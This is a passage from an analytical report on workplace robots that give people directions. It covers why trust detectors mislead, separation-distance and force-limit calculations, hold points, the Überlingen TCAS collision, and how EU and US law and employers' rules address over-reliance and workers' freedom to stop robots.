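That figure probably overstates how well the method would work on new people. The experiment produced only 210 real comparisons. The team added 630 artificial ones, gave each the most common label among its five nearest real examples, and apparently evaluated the models on the enlarged set. The best model combined three others, one of which classifies cases by their nearest neighbours, much as the team labelled the artificial data.

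A more basic problem is that the model predicts which of two motions a person prefers, not whether they trust the robot too much. Estimating that would also require knowing how often the robot is wrong. The signals are also ambiguous because they vary between people. Across the group, participants tended to look at the task less when they preferred the new motion, but for one participant the opposite was true. The team has not yet tested a robot that adapts to these estimates while someone works with it.

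Even a detector of overtrust that really was 84% accurate would give many false warnings. Suppose a worker trusts the robot too much in 100 of 1,000 moments, and the detector is right 84% of the time whether or not the worker is overtrusting. It will flag 84 of those 100 moments, but also 144 of the other 900, so nearly two thirds of its warnings will be false. People who get many false warnings tend to ignore them.

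The aim of the adaptation matters as much as its accuracy. Campagna and colleagues want robots to adjust their behaviour to foster trust. This may usefully make cooperation smoother, but a system that learns whatever raises trust could make an unreliable robot more persuasive without making it more reliable. In Manor and colleagues' experiment, students copied an attentive robot dog's wrong answers about as often as those of a more competent dog, which shows how this might happen. An adaptive robot would need a different target, such as how often workers reject its wrong directions, and measuring that would require someone to know which directions were wrong.

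Wearable sensors also raise privacy concerns. Campagna and colleagues had participants wear motion trackers, and Biton and colleagues had students wear heart-rate sensors. At work, an employer could use the same data to see who is tired, anxious or slow, and few workers could easily refuse to wear the equipment. Biton and colleagues consider such measurements more suitable for short evaluations with privacy safeguards than for continuous monitoring.

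A simpler system might ignore trust and record only whether the worker turned their head to the left before stepping into the aisle. This requires less data and measures the check directly, but it couldn't show whether the worker had taken in what was there. Manzey and colleagues found a similar problem with students who opened the right readings but misremembered them.

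## Slower motion, hold points and safeguards that do not depend on the worker

A robot arm moving at one metre a second reaches a worker's hand 30 centimetres away in 0.3 seconds. At a quarter of that speed it takes 1.2 seconds, which may be long enough for an attentive person to pull away. Slower motion gives workers more time to react without requiring them to be more suspicious. It does little for someone who is looking elsewhere, so engineers also build safeguards that slow or stop a robot whether or not anybody is paying attention.

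### Keeping a moving robot at a distance

In speed and separation monitoring, sensors measure how far a person is from the robot, and the control system slows or stops the robot before the two can meet. The distance between them must be long enough for the robot to stop even if the person keeps walking towards it. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, report that the current edition of ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, puts the formulas for this distance in a binding annex. They come from an earlier technical specification, and *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) sets out the terms:

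S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

S_h is how far the person travels while the system reacts and the robot stops. S_r is how far the robot travels while the system reacts, and S_s is how far it travels while braking. C allows for a hand or arm reaching into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it. Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose an arm is moving towards a worker at 1 metre a second. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) says that if the sensors don't measure the worker's speed, the calculation assumes 1.6 metres a second. The other values come from a laboratory set-up described in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026). That system takes 0.15 seconds to react. The arm then slows by 2.5 metres a second every second, so it needs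 another 0.4 seconds to stop. The system also keeps a minimum distance of 0.25 metres, which in this example covers reach and both measurement errors.

| Part of the distance | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Person's travel | 1.6 × (0.15 + 0.40) | 0.88 m |
| Robot's travel while the system reacts | 1.0 × 0.15 | 0.15 m |
| Robot's travel while braking | 1.0² ÷ (2 × 2.5) | 0.20 m |
| Reach and measurement error | fixed allowance | 0.25 m |
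| Protective distance | sum | 1.48 m |

If the worker comes closer than the protective distance of 1.48 metres, the arm has to slow down. At one metre it may move at about 0.56 metres a second, and at 0.49 metres it must stand still. More than half of the protective distance allows for how far the person walks before the arm stops. A slower arm travels less and stops sooner, so the person also covers less ground in that time. At half the speed, the protective distance falls to about 0.94 metres.

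The calculated distance is only as reliable as its inputs. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) calculated 1.17 metres for its robot but allowed only 0.1 millimetres for everything except travel. With an allowance of 0.25 metres, the distance would have been 1.42 metres. In an example from *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics*, an arm with a top speed of 5 metres a second stops in 0.1 seconds and 50 millimetres. But an arm that braked evenly from that speed in that time would travel 250 millimetres. The published distance of 0.236 metres therefore looks about 20 centimetres too short, even before reach is included.

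Many robot cells use a laser scanner with two fields, as *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes. The arm slows when someone enters the outer field and stops when they enter the inner one. While they are in the outer field, its speed is proportional to their distance from the inner one. If the inner field extends 1.5 metres from the robot and the outer one 3 metres, the arm runs at half speed when a person is 2.25 metres away.

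Slower motion can greatly reduce production. Parma and colleagues simulated 15,000 seconds of picking and placing, using recorded movements of a person. With standard monitoring, the arm averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed 41 laps of its task. With a version that let it swerve away from the person, the arm completed 994 laps but strayed much further from the planned path. The researchers warn that such detours could confuse the operator, which matters when workers treat the arm's movements as directions.

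Slower motion would cause a smaller loss if the worker came near the arm only occasionally. But an employer whose robot moves slowly all day has a reason to shrink the detection fields or switch them off. Hartmann and colleagues say the current standard includes guidance on preventing people from bypassing safeguards at loading stations.

### Limiting the force of contact

Power and force limiting allows the robot to touch a person, but not hard enough to exceed a limit for the part of the body it touches. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) explains how engineers turn a limit on the energy of the impact into a limit on speed. In a simple model where the body part behaves like a spring, the highest permitted speed is

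v = F ÷ √(μk), where μ = m_r m_h ÷ (m_r + m_h)

Here F is the largest permitted force, k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_r and m_h are the effective masses of the robot and the body part.

For example, with a force limit of 150 newtons, a stiffness of 50,000 newtons per metre, an effective arm mass of 10 kilograms and an effective hand mass of 0.6 kilograms, the arm may hit a free hand at up to 0.89 metres a second. If the hand is resting against a table and can't recoil, μ rises to the full 10 kilograms and the speed limit falls to 0.21 metres a second. The standard therefore distinguishes brief impacts from clamping, and it lists limits for 29 regions of the body.

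A sharp tool can cut someone even with a gentle touch, which is one reason to assess the whole task rather than the robot arm alone. ISO (2025) no longer uses the term "collaborative robot" in its standard, because only a particular application can be shown to be safe for collaboration.

### Stops, switches and interlocks

A protective stop halts the robot automatically, for example when someone breaks the beams of a light curtain. Somebody has to press a button to trigger an emergency stop, and a worker pinned by the robot's arm may not be able to reach it.

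A robot with an enabling switch moves only while the worker holds the switch. The three-position type also stops the robot if the worker clenches their hand in fright. An interlock makes one action depend on another. For example, opening a gate stops the robot. A restart interlock then keeps it stopped until somebody deliberately resets it.

A reset shows only that the person who pressed the button believed the space was empty. At the Ottogi factory in Goseong, staff restarted a robot while a man was still inside. Requiring another button press might not have saved him, but a sensor covering the place where he was working could have.

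*Understanding situational and mode awareness for safe human-robot collaboration* (Gopinath and Johansen, 2018) describes a laboratory station that combines several of these safeguards. A large industrial robot brings a 20-kilogram engine cover to a handover position. The light curtain at the entrance then switches off, a red light turns green, and a worker goes in. The worker guides the robot by hand while holding two enabling switches, so a bump against the tool shouldn't set the robot moving. The worker then leaves and presses a button outside the fence, which turns the light curtain back on.

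Putting the button outside the fence is good design because the worker has to leave the danger area to press it. But three or four people operate the station, and the one at the button might overlook a colleague. Pressure-sensitive mats therefore trigger an emergency stop if anyone is standing in the robot's part of the station.

The green light is riskier because it means the worker may enter, and it comes on just as the light curtain switches off. If a single faulty signal controlled both, the worker would get a false all clear and lose a safeguard at the same time.

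### Why the safeguard must be separate

Suppose a robot's software gives a wrong direction once in every 2,000, and a separate stop fails once in every 10,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both will happen together once in 20 million directions, or once in 50,000 shifts at 400 directions a shift. If the stop relies on the same misread scanner data as the direction, both could fail together once every five shifts.

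This is why engineers use safety-rated functions, which they design and test to a stated probability of dangerous failure. According to Hartmann and colleagues, on most industrial robots these functions must reach performance level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. Small, slow and weak robots may meet a lower level.

*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency-stop system with an estimated 7.35 dangerous failures per billion hours. The system has two switches that can each cut the power, and its automatic tests detect at least 99% of dangerous failures. Estimates like this cover component failures but not mistakes such as installing a light curtain too close to the robot.

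Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a similar system around a small humanoid, with the light curtain and safety controller outside the robot. The humanoid also had its own laser-based obstacle stop, but they left this out of their safety case because they hadn't established how reliable it was or whether it was independent. Similarly, a warehouse robot's built-in obstacle detection may prevent many collisions, but an employer shouldn't count it as a separate safeguard if the green lamp relies on the same sensor.

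### What these safeguards miss

All of these measures prevent the robot from hitting someone, or from hitting them too hard. They do not protect a worker who steps into the path of a forklift because a stationary robot showed a green lamp. They do not prevent a robot from handing over a bolt that is too weak, or from leading people towards a fire while keeping a safe distance from them. The standard for robot cells also does not cover hazards from the mobility of robots mounted on mobile platforms or driverless trucks.

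Such directions need safeguards that use other evidence. A sensor in the aisle could lock a gate while a forklift is there. A powered screwdriver could stay off until the worker scans a bolt of the right grade. Both would work even if the worker believed everything the robot indicated.

SafeWork NSW's *Guidelines for Safe Collaborative Robot Design and Implementation* (2022), from the Australian state of New South Wales, recommends design changes and safeguards before warnings and training. It scores each risk from 1 to 3 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiplies the scores. In one example, only floor markings keep people away from a cobot, and the risk scores 2 × 3 × 3 = 18. Adding a laser scanner for separation monitoring lowers the likelihood score to 1 and the total to 6.

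A wrong green lamp might score 3 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 3 for detection, because it looks exactly like a correct one. These scores multiply to 9, which falls in the guide's "high" band even though the error is rare. The scale is crude, since a likelihood of 1 could mean one error in 2,000 or one in two million. But scoring detection is useful because it prevents an employer from assuming that the worker will notice the error.

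The guide's first option is to eliminate the hazard. If the lamp gives workers no information they need, the employer could remove it.

### Hold points and steps that people can reverse

A hold point is a step at which the robot waits until a person has confirmed something, so the check has no time limit. Salazar-Villacis and Benyahia (2026), in *The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics*, recommend hold points for laboratories where people and robots work together. The planning software requests human approval at points that people have chosen in advance, where they can also override the robot.

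They don't test whether approvals catch mistakes, and they list operators' workload and trust among the unsolved problems. They also recommend that laboratories publish logs of safety incidents and of how robots recovered from errors. Logs of what people approved or rejected at each hold point would help show whether anyone was really checking.

The best place for a hold point is just before an irreversible step. Suppose a laboratory robot is adding five reagents to a flask. If it fetches and pours them one at a time, a person has to approve five steps. The robot could instead line up all five bottles first, so that the person can check all the labels at once and replace any wrong bottle before pouring starts. Similarly, an assembly worker could fit all the bolts loosely and check their grades before tightening any.

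Making a step reversible can remove the need for approval. For example, the robot does not need to wait for confirmation at every bin if there is a scan at the packing station.

Hold points take little time if there are few of them. If nobody can reverse five of a shift's 400 directions, waiting 30 seconds at each of those five adds two and a half minutes.

### When approval becomes a reflex

Even five hold points a shift can become routine. If the robot is wrong at one in 2,000 of them, a worker will encounter an error about once every 400 shifts, or nearly two years of work. By then, they may be approving each step automatically. This is especially likely when the screen shows only the robot's own data, or when saying no means calling a supervisor and delaying everyone else.

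Confirmation is more useful when it is part of the check. A worker can press an "OK" button without looking at the bottle. Scanning the label is harder to do without picking up the bottle, and a computer can compare the scan with the recipe, so the worker no longer has to notice a small difference between two names. But the comparison must use the original recipe, because a list the robot produced may contain the same mistake as its instructions.

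The robot also has to keep waiting if nobody answers. Gopinath and Johansen reproduce a ten-level scale of automation on which a level-5 machine acts only if a person approves, while a level-6 machine acts unless a person vetoes it. A robot that asks for confirmation but carries on after ten seconds without an answer is at level 6, regardless of how its button is labelled. A worker who is busy or still checking would then approve the step by default.

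A hold point should be removed if the worker's answer has no consequences or the worker has no independent way to find the answer, because such a request mainly shifts blame onto the worker. Removing it leaves the worker more attention for the few approvals that matter.

### When stopping is dangerous

Holding or stopping a robot is not always safe. If a fixed arm loses power, its brakes can usually hold it still, but a walking humanoid falls over and may land on the person the stop was meant to protect.

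Ding and colleagues' humanoid is designed to keep its balance while coming to a controlled stop. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to put that foot down first. Stopping too sharply can also knock it over. A safe stop depends on the robot's own balancing software, and nobody has established how often that software fails.

The team measured 0.3 to 1.0 seconds for the stop itself and put the longest total response at about 1.1 seconds, assuming a normal wireless delay of up to 39 milliseconds. A delay of 192 milliseconds, the longest the system allows before it treats the connection as lost, would raise the total to about 1.27 seconds. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers about two metres, more than the shorter side of the robot's 3-by-1.5-metre workspace.

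The team interrupted the robot's communications in 12 trials, and each time the robot reached a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging but weak evidence of reliability, because a robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still get through 12 trials without a fall about 28% of the time.

Other robots can stop at a bad moment too. An arm might halt while holding a heavy casting over someone or clamping a person's hand against a table. A laboratory robot might stop stirring a mixture that then overheats. The trade article *Physical AI Safety* (Gill-Lakhowal, 2026) recommends deciding in advance how a robot should exit each action it has begun, then testing this by withdrawing the robot's permission to act at random points.

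The right response to the clamped hand is to release it, but the casting may need to be lowered onto a stand. A single stop button does the same thing in both cases, so engineers have to plan for each, and workers need to know how to free a colleague when the power is off.

### Instructions to obey without checking

Workers have good reason to obey some instructions at once. They may have no time to check, and the robot may detect something they can't. Wrongly ignoring an instruction can also do far more harm than wrongly obeying it. Suppose only one in ten of a robot's "stop" warnings is genuine and each stop takes three seconds. Workers who always obey lose 27 seconds to false alarms for every real danger they avoid, which is a small loss if the danger is a forklift. This reasoning doesn't extend to "go", because wrongly obeying that instruction is the more harmful mistake.

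Pilots receive instructions of this kind from TCAS, a collision-avoidance system carried by airliners. It exchanges signals with nearby aircraft and estimates when they will come closest. If a collision is possible, it issues an instruction to climb or descend, usually 15 to 35 seconds before that point. The systems on two aircraft coordinate, so that one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend". Pilots have about five seconds to begin responding, which is too little time to work out the geometry themselves, especially at night.

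On 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were on course to collide over Überlingen in southern Germany. An air traffic controller noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the onboard collision-avoidance system, TCAS, issued instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The DHL crew followed TCAS. The Russian crew followed the controller, who repeated his instruction without knowing what TCAS had advised. Both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

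Looking outside was a poor check for the Russian crew, partly because the controller had told them the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left. The controller and the collision-avoidance system, TCAS, also gave them opposite instructions. German investigators found that the rules on using TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. There had been a warning in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines jets nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's order to descend instead of TCAS's instruction to climb.

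International rules now require pilots to follow TCAS even when a controller disagrees, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. This works because engineers have tested the system extensively, it has one narrow purpose, and everyone knows in advance that its advice takes priority. Obeying TCAS didn't save the DHL crew, because the other crew followed a different rule.

The evacuation robots in the experiments met none of these conditions. Nobody had shown that they could find exits reliably, they had other jobs besides evacuation, and participants had no rule for what to do when the robot and an exit sign disagreed.

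A warehouse could use a single stop tone, which should come from a safety-rated sensor and mean only "stand still". Workers should know that the tone overrides the picking screen, the green lamp and a supervisor telling them to hurry. The system would also have to stop the forklift, or sound the tone early enough that nobody stops in its path. The employer would need to record false alarms and fix their causes.

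In this arrangement, somebody still checks the instruction, but during design and testing, when there is time. Workers can safely give up their own check only if that earlier one has been done.

### Choosing a measure for each direction

The table sorts the main kinds of direction by how long a worker has, whether they can reverse the result and what else could catch a mistake. The times are rough, and an employer would need to measure them on site.

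| Direction | Time available | Can people reverse it? | Independent safeguard | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the item from this bin" | Up to an hour | Yes, until the parcel leaves | Scan at the packing station | Let the picker follow the light, and keep the scan |
| "Fit this bolt" | Until the worker tightens it | With difficulty afterwards | Often none | Hold point: scan the grade before the screwdriver will run |
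| "Add this reagent" | As long as the robot waits | No | Label scan against the original recipe | Line up all the bottles, then one hold point before pouring |
| "Lift this part" | A second or two | Not after an injury | Scale at the handover position | Block the handover if the weight is wrong |
| "The aisle is clear" | About two seconds | No | Separate sensor and gate, if installed | Install them, or remove the lamp |
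| An arm pauses and seems safe to reach under | A fraction of a second | No | Separation monitoring or monitored standstill; locked-out power for repairs | Forbid reaching in unless one of these is active |
| "Follow me to the exit" | Seconds to minutes | Only while another way out is open | Marked exits and evacuation drills | Give the marked exits priority over the robot |
| "Stop" | Less than a second | Usually | Automatic stop for the forklift or robot | Obey at once and check afterwards |

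## What safety standards, law and employers' rules require

EU law divides responsibility for installing safeguards between the company that makes the robot and the employer that uses it, while US workplace safety law puts it almost entirely on the employer. One such safeguard is a gate that stays locked while a forklift is in the aisle, which protects the worker even when the robot's lamp wrongly shows green. Most of the detailed rules in both the EU and the US deal with machines that hit, crush or cut people, so they are less suited to a robot that wrongly signals that it is safe to reach in.

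### What a robot's maker must do

From 20 January 2027, companies that sell machinery in the EU must follow *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. An employer that builds a robot cell for its own use counts as the manufacturer and has the same duties. Machines built specially for temporary use in research laboratories are exempt. Robots that reached the market under the old directive can stay in circulation, so many workers will use them for years.

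A robot's maker must first remove hazards through design, then add protective devices, and only then warn users about any remaining risk. SafeWork NSW recommends much the same order in its guide to collaborative robots. A maker therefore can't rely on a warning in the manual for a danger it could have removed.

The rules on preventing robots from hitting people are clear. The maker must design moving parts to avoid the risk of dangerous contact, and must add guards or protective devices if some risk remains. A self-driving robot must either work inside a protected zone or detect people and obstacles near it.

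No rule deals directly with wrong directions, but several are relevant. The strongest requires that "reasonably foreseeable human errors during operation shall not lead to hazardous situations". Given the experiments on over-reliance, a maker could hardly argue that following a green lamp is unforeseeable. Another rule requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations. Both rules clearly apply if a false green lamp sends a worker into the robot's own path.

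The forklift is a harder case. The maker must assess the risks from machines that work together under common control, so if the same software runs the robot and the forklift, the assessment must cover a false signal from the lamp. If a person drives the forklift, the maker could argue that the danger comes from somebody else's machine. That argument is weak when the lamp is designed for shared aisles, but the wording of the requirement doesn't clearly rule it out.

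Warning devices and the information needed to control a machine must be unambiguous, and the information must also be easy to understand. This could help with a lamp that the engineer intends to mean the machine's route is clear, but the worker takes to mean their own route is clear. On mobile machines, if a warning or signalling device is essential for safety, its failure must be apparent to the operator. Bainbridge similarly wrote that automatic systems should fail obviously. But a lamp that lights up properly while a forklift is coming hasn't failed in this sense, so these rules do more to make signals clear than to make them accurate.

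The rules on stopping leave a similar gap. If a stop control leaves the motors powered, the control system must monitor and maintain the stop. This covers an arm in monitored standstill, but not one that pauses between two program steps, because that arm hasn't received a stop command.

Under the regulation, the operator must be able to make sure that nobody is in the danger zone before a machine starts, or the control system must prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must warn people early enough for them to leave or prevent the start. These rules address the kind of accident that killed the man at the Ottogi factory, although EU law did not apply there. No similar rule requires that a worker have time to check a green lamp.

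The Machinery Regulation also deals with some causes of over-reliance. To reduce fatigue and stress, makers must take account of principles such as avoiding machine-set work rates and monitoring that needs long concentration. Where relevant, machines whose behaviour evolves must communicate what they are going to do and why. But makers have to reduce stress only "to the minimum possible", which is much more open to dispute than a limit on force or speed.

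### Which robots count as high-risk

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its strictest duties on systems it classes as high-risk. An AI system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also be high-risk because its use is on a separate list, which includes some kinds of worker management.

Since 27 July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has defined "safety component" more narrowly. A component now has a safety function only if its maker intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Functions that only assist the user or improve efficiency don't count. A maker could therefore argue that the green lamp isn't a safety component by describing it as a convenience for pickers.

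But a component also counts if its failure endangers people, whatever the maker intended. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published before the amendment, treat incorrect outputs and timing errors as such failures. On this reading, the lamp that misses a forklift and the arm that starts a handover too early have both failed.

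The Machinery Regulation does not require an outside assessment for most robots. It lists products that need special assessment procedures, and robots as such are not on the list. The list includes devices that detect people, and safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. If a robot contains a self-evolving safety system, the entry covers only that system. The wording does not make clear whether the entry covers a model that stops learning before the robot is sold.

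The table gives the likely result for four systems, assuming they all use AI. Courts have not yet interpreted these rules, so the results are only interpretations of the text.

| What the system does | Likely status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stops an arm when a camera detects a person | High-risk | Its purpose is to prevent injury, and devices that detect people are on the machinery list |
| Lights a lamp to show walkers that an aisle is clear | Probably not high-risk | Its failure could injure someone, but it isn't on the list unless it also works as a protective device |
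| Chooses which bin to light | Not high-risk in most cases | A wrong bin rarely endangers anyone |
| Gives pickers tasks based on their individual behaviour | High-risk | This use is on the worker-management list |

The system that stops the robot when a person is in the way therefore gets more scrutiny than the system that tells the person to walk. This makes sense for preventing collisions, but it is poorly suited to preventing harm from wrong instructions.

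Under the EU Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement has no effect on whether an AI system is high-risk, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026), a law firm's blog post. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that for employment decisions, what matters most is how much the system influences the outcome, even if a manager formally decides. An employer therefore can't avoid the rules by having a supervisor approve whatever the software proposes.

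### Later dates, and a separate route for machinery

The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including worker management, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products. A system on the market before its date is generally exempt unless its design changes significantly. Further units of the same model can also be exempt, so a warehouse could keep installing task-allocation software that was on the market before December 2027 for some time after the duties start.

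The amendment also moved machinery to a different part of the AI Act, so very few of the Act's articles apply to it directly. The Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's design requirements, including human oversight. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a maker will in principle not need a separate assessment under the AI Act. This avoids duplicate paperwork, and need not weaken protection if the new requirements are as strict as the AI Act's.

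However, the list of articles to carry over does not include Article 26, which sets out employers' duties. Makers of high-risk robots will therefore have to design for human oversight, but the AI Act's matching duties on employers will not apply to those robots unless lawmakers add them elsewhere. Employers still have duties under general workplace safety law, and under the AI Act if they use a listed worker-management system.

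### What human oversight has to include

The current text of Article 14 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The maker must build in the necessary oversight measures, identify measures for the employer to carry out, or do both.

The people assigned to oversee the system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and have a stop button or similar way to bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". The article requires makers to enable overseers to stay aware that they may rely on the system too much, a tendency it calls automation bias.

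Article 14 therefore covers wrong directions as well as collisions. A worker can disregard a bin light or override an instruction to enter an aisle. But the article protects oversight only by the people the employer has assigned to it. If the employer has assigned a supervisor in a control room, the picker who sees the light may have no role in oversight.

It also sets no minimum time for a check. Oversight arguably isn't effective if a worker has two seconds for a check that takes 2.2, but the text doesn't require the maker to measure either time. The awareness requirement is even weaker, since the students in Skitka's experiment were aware that their aid could be wrong and often followed it anyway.

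The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of employers using a high-risk system. Employers must follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, they must suspend use and inform the maker or distributor and the authorities. They must also tell affected workers and their representatives before putting the system into use.

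These duties come closer to addressing the conditions in which people over-rely on machines. A picker who would lose a bonus by stopping to check lacks real authority, even if the job description includes it, and an overseer who watches 30 robots alone lacks support. A serious weakness is that the duties won't automatically apply to the robots for which makers must provide oversight.

Employers also have a general duty to take measures that support staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, so employers do not have to guarantee any particular level of understanding. Article 2 of the Act allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers stronger protection (Osborne Clarke's marked-up text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

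### Records of what the robot did

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires employers to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. The Machinery Regulation requires machines whose behaviour evolves to be able to record data on the safety decisions made by their software-based safety systems. This data must be kept for a year, solely to show an authority that the machine meets the requirements.

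These records could help an inspector learn why a robot failed to stop for someone. They may not show that a lamp was green, because a lamp sold as an aid to pickers isn't a safety system. The rule also doesn't give injured workers a right to see the data. If employers want to know how often workers follow wrong directions, they will have to record the directions and keep those records after near misses.

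### ISO 10218 and robots that have to balance

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has one part for companies that make industrial robots and another for those that build them into a workplace. It explains in detail how to keep a robot from hitting people, or from hitting them too hard, including how to calculate protective distances. A robot could meet all of these requirements and still light up the wrong bin for a worker or hand them the wrong bolt.

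The standard covers whole applications, so the company that installs the robot can address wrong directions by including false signals in its risk assessment. But the company would have to identify the lamp as a hazard, and the standard's formulas for distance and force won't help it decide whether the lamp is reliable enough.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In the EU, a maker that follows an officially recognised standard can presume that its machine meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), until recognised standards are available under the Machinery Regulation, makers must still assess risks using current technical standards. Where the standards have gaps, makers therefore still have a duty to assess risks, but it is harder for them to know when they have done enough.

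Work began in 2025 on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for humanoids and other industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively, whether on legs or wheels. Until it is finished, manufacturers must make their own case for safety, as Ding and colleagues did when they put a light curtain around a small humanoid.

The Machinery Regulation also covers walking robots, but some of its rules fit them badly. A machine must be stable enough not to fall over during use, and a power failure must not create a dangerous situation, but a walking robot that loses power will probably fall. Where current technology can't fully meet the regulation's goals, the maker has to come as close as possible. For a humanoid, that may mean keeping people out of its reach.

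A standard that made humanoids fall less often wouldn't make their directions more reliable. This matters because people may follow a humanoid more readily than a plainer robot, as they did in the UC Merced evacuations.

### The position in the United States

OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, has no standard specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and on locking out power during maintenance apply to them. Lockout addresses one of the most dangerous false cues, a robot that looks as if it has stopped for good. If the employer enforces it, lockout protects workers even when they misread the robot.

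Other dangers fall under the general duty clause of the 1970 Occupational Safety and Health Act, which requires employers to keep workplaces free from "recognized hazards" that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The clause could cover a lamp that signals workers to walk in front of forklifts, because it isn't limited to hazards from contact with a machine.

The general duty clause covers only "recognized" hazards. OSHA generally has to show that the employer or its industry knew of the hazard and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. Industry standards, such as the US version of ISO 10218, can help prove this for collisions. OSHA has much less evidence to use when a robot gives wrong directions, because accident records seldom show what the robot signalled. Poor records can therefore weaken the employer's legal duty as well as the research.

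The employer's duty doesn't depend on who designed the lamp. A US robot maker mainly faces lawsuits after an injury, as Litton did after Robert Williams's death. The threat of a large award may encourage careful design, but no government body has to approve an ordinary warehouse robot before an employer installs it.

### Targets and staffing

Employers decide how much time workers have to check a robot's directions, whatever the robot's maker intended. Suppose a picker gets 400 directions in a shift, and 40 of them could injure somebody and need an eight-second check each. The employer has to allow 320 seconds, or just over five minutes, for those checks when it sets the production target. If it bases the target on the robot's fastest pace instead, every check puts the picker further behind.

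EU law has required employers since 1989 to adapt work to the individual, partly to relieve monotony and reduce work at a predetermined rate. A more specific California law, in force since 2022, prohibits warehouse employers from making workers meet a quota that prevents them from complying with health and safety law. Neither law specifies how much time to allow for a check, so employers still have to measure how long their workers need.

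Lowering the target may not be enough to get workers to check the robot's instructions. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, on-screen timers alone made people rely more on wrong advice. A display of each picker's speed might have a similar effect, even without a formal quota. Many students who could choose a cobot's speed turned it up and then had to keep pace with it, so an employer may also need to cap the robot's speed.

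Staffing matters most when one person oversees many robots from a distance. The Machinery Regulation requires that the remote supervisor of a self-driving machine get a complete and accurate view of how it is moving and working, along with alerts about danger. The supervisor can then stop the machine or move it to a safe position. This arrangement is a sensible way to detect a robot that is stuck or about to hit something.

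One supervisor overseeing 30 robots remotely could not practically check every direction they give. If each robot gives 400 directions in an eight-hour shift, a new one appears every 2.4 seconds on average. Spending 2.2 seconds checking each would take up almost the whole shift, even if the directions came at regular intervals. The employer would need more supervisors, far fewer directions that depend on a remote check, or safeguards near the worker.

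### Permission to stop or refuse

The Machinery Regulation requires a stop control at every workstation, so workers will usually have a button within reach. Whether they press it depends partly on what they expect to happen if they do. People in San Martin and colleagues' puzzle experiment put off asking for help, and some worried about being judged. A worker with a quota and a supervisor nearby has more reason to hesitate than they did.

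The law sometimes protects workers who refuse dangerous work. Under the EU's 1989 directive, workers who leave their post because of serious, imminent and unavoidable danger must not suffer for it. US workers can refuse a task if they reasonably believe it could kill or seriously injure them. Usually, there must also be too little time to call in an inspector, and the workers must have asked the employer to fix the problem where possible.

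Neither rule helps a picker much if they only suspect that a lamp is wrong. The suspicion will often be mistaken, because a reliable robot's directions are nearly always right. An employer's rule therefore has to go further than the law. It should let any worker stop a robot or refuse a direction without permission, and without a penalty if the robot was right.

Such a rule need not take much working time. If 50 workers each stop a robot unnecessarily twice a month and lose two minutes each time, they lose 200 minutes out of about 8,000 working hours, or roughly 0.04%. The loss would be larger if one stop halted a whole production line, and workers need separate instructions for machines that are dangerous to stop. For an ordinary shelf robot, though, punishing mistaken stops would save very little time and might discourage workers from making necessary ones.

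The employer should record each time a worker refuses a robot's instruction. If several workers refuse to act on the same green lamp, the lamp may have a faulty sensor or be badly placed. If one worker keeps refusing correct directions, that person may need better information about how reliable the robot is. The record is useful only if workers believe it won't count against them, since otherwise they will stop reporting their doubts.

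### Whether oversight makes the worker a scapegoat

A worker can be blamed for following a wrong direction without checking it, or for causing a delay by refusing a right one. Critics of human oversight worry that it makes this problem worse. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because they take the blame for a system they had little control over.

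The objection is strongest where the worker has no real chance to find the error. Bainbridge called that kind of monitoring an impossible task, and a legal label doesn't change that. The employer may even feel safer because it has a signature or a button press to show afterwards.

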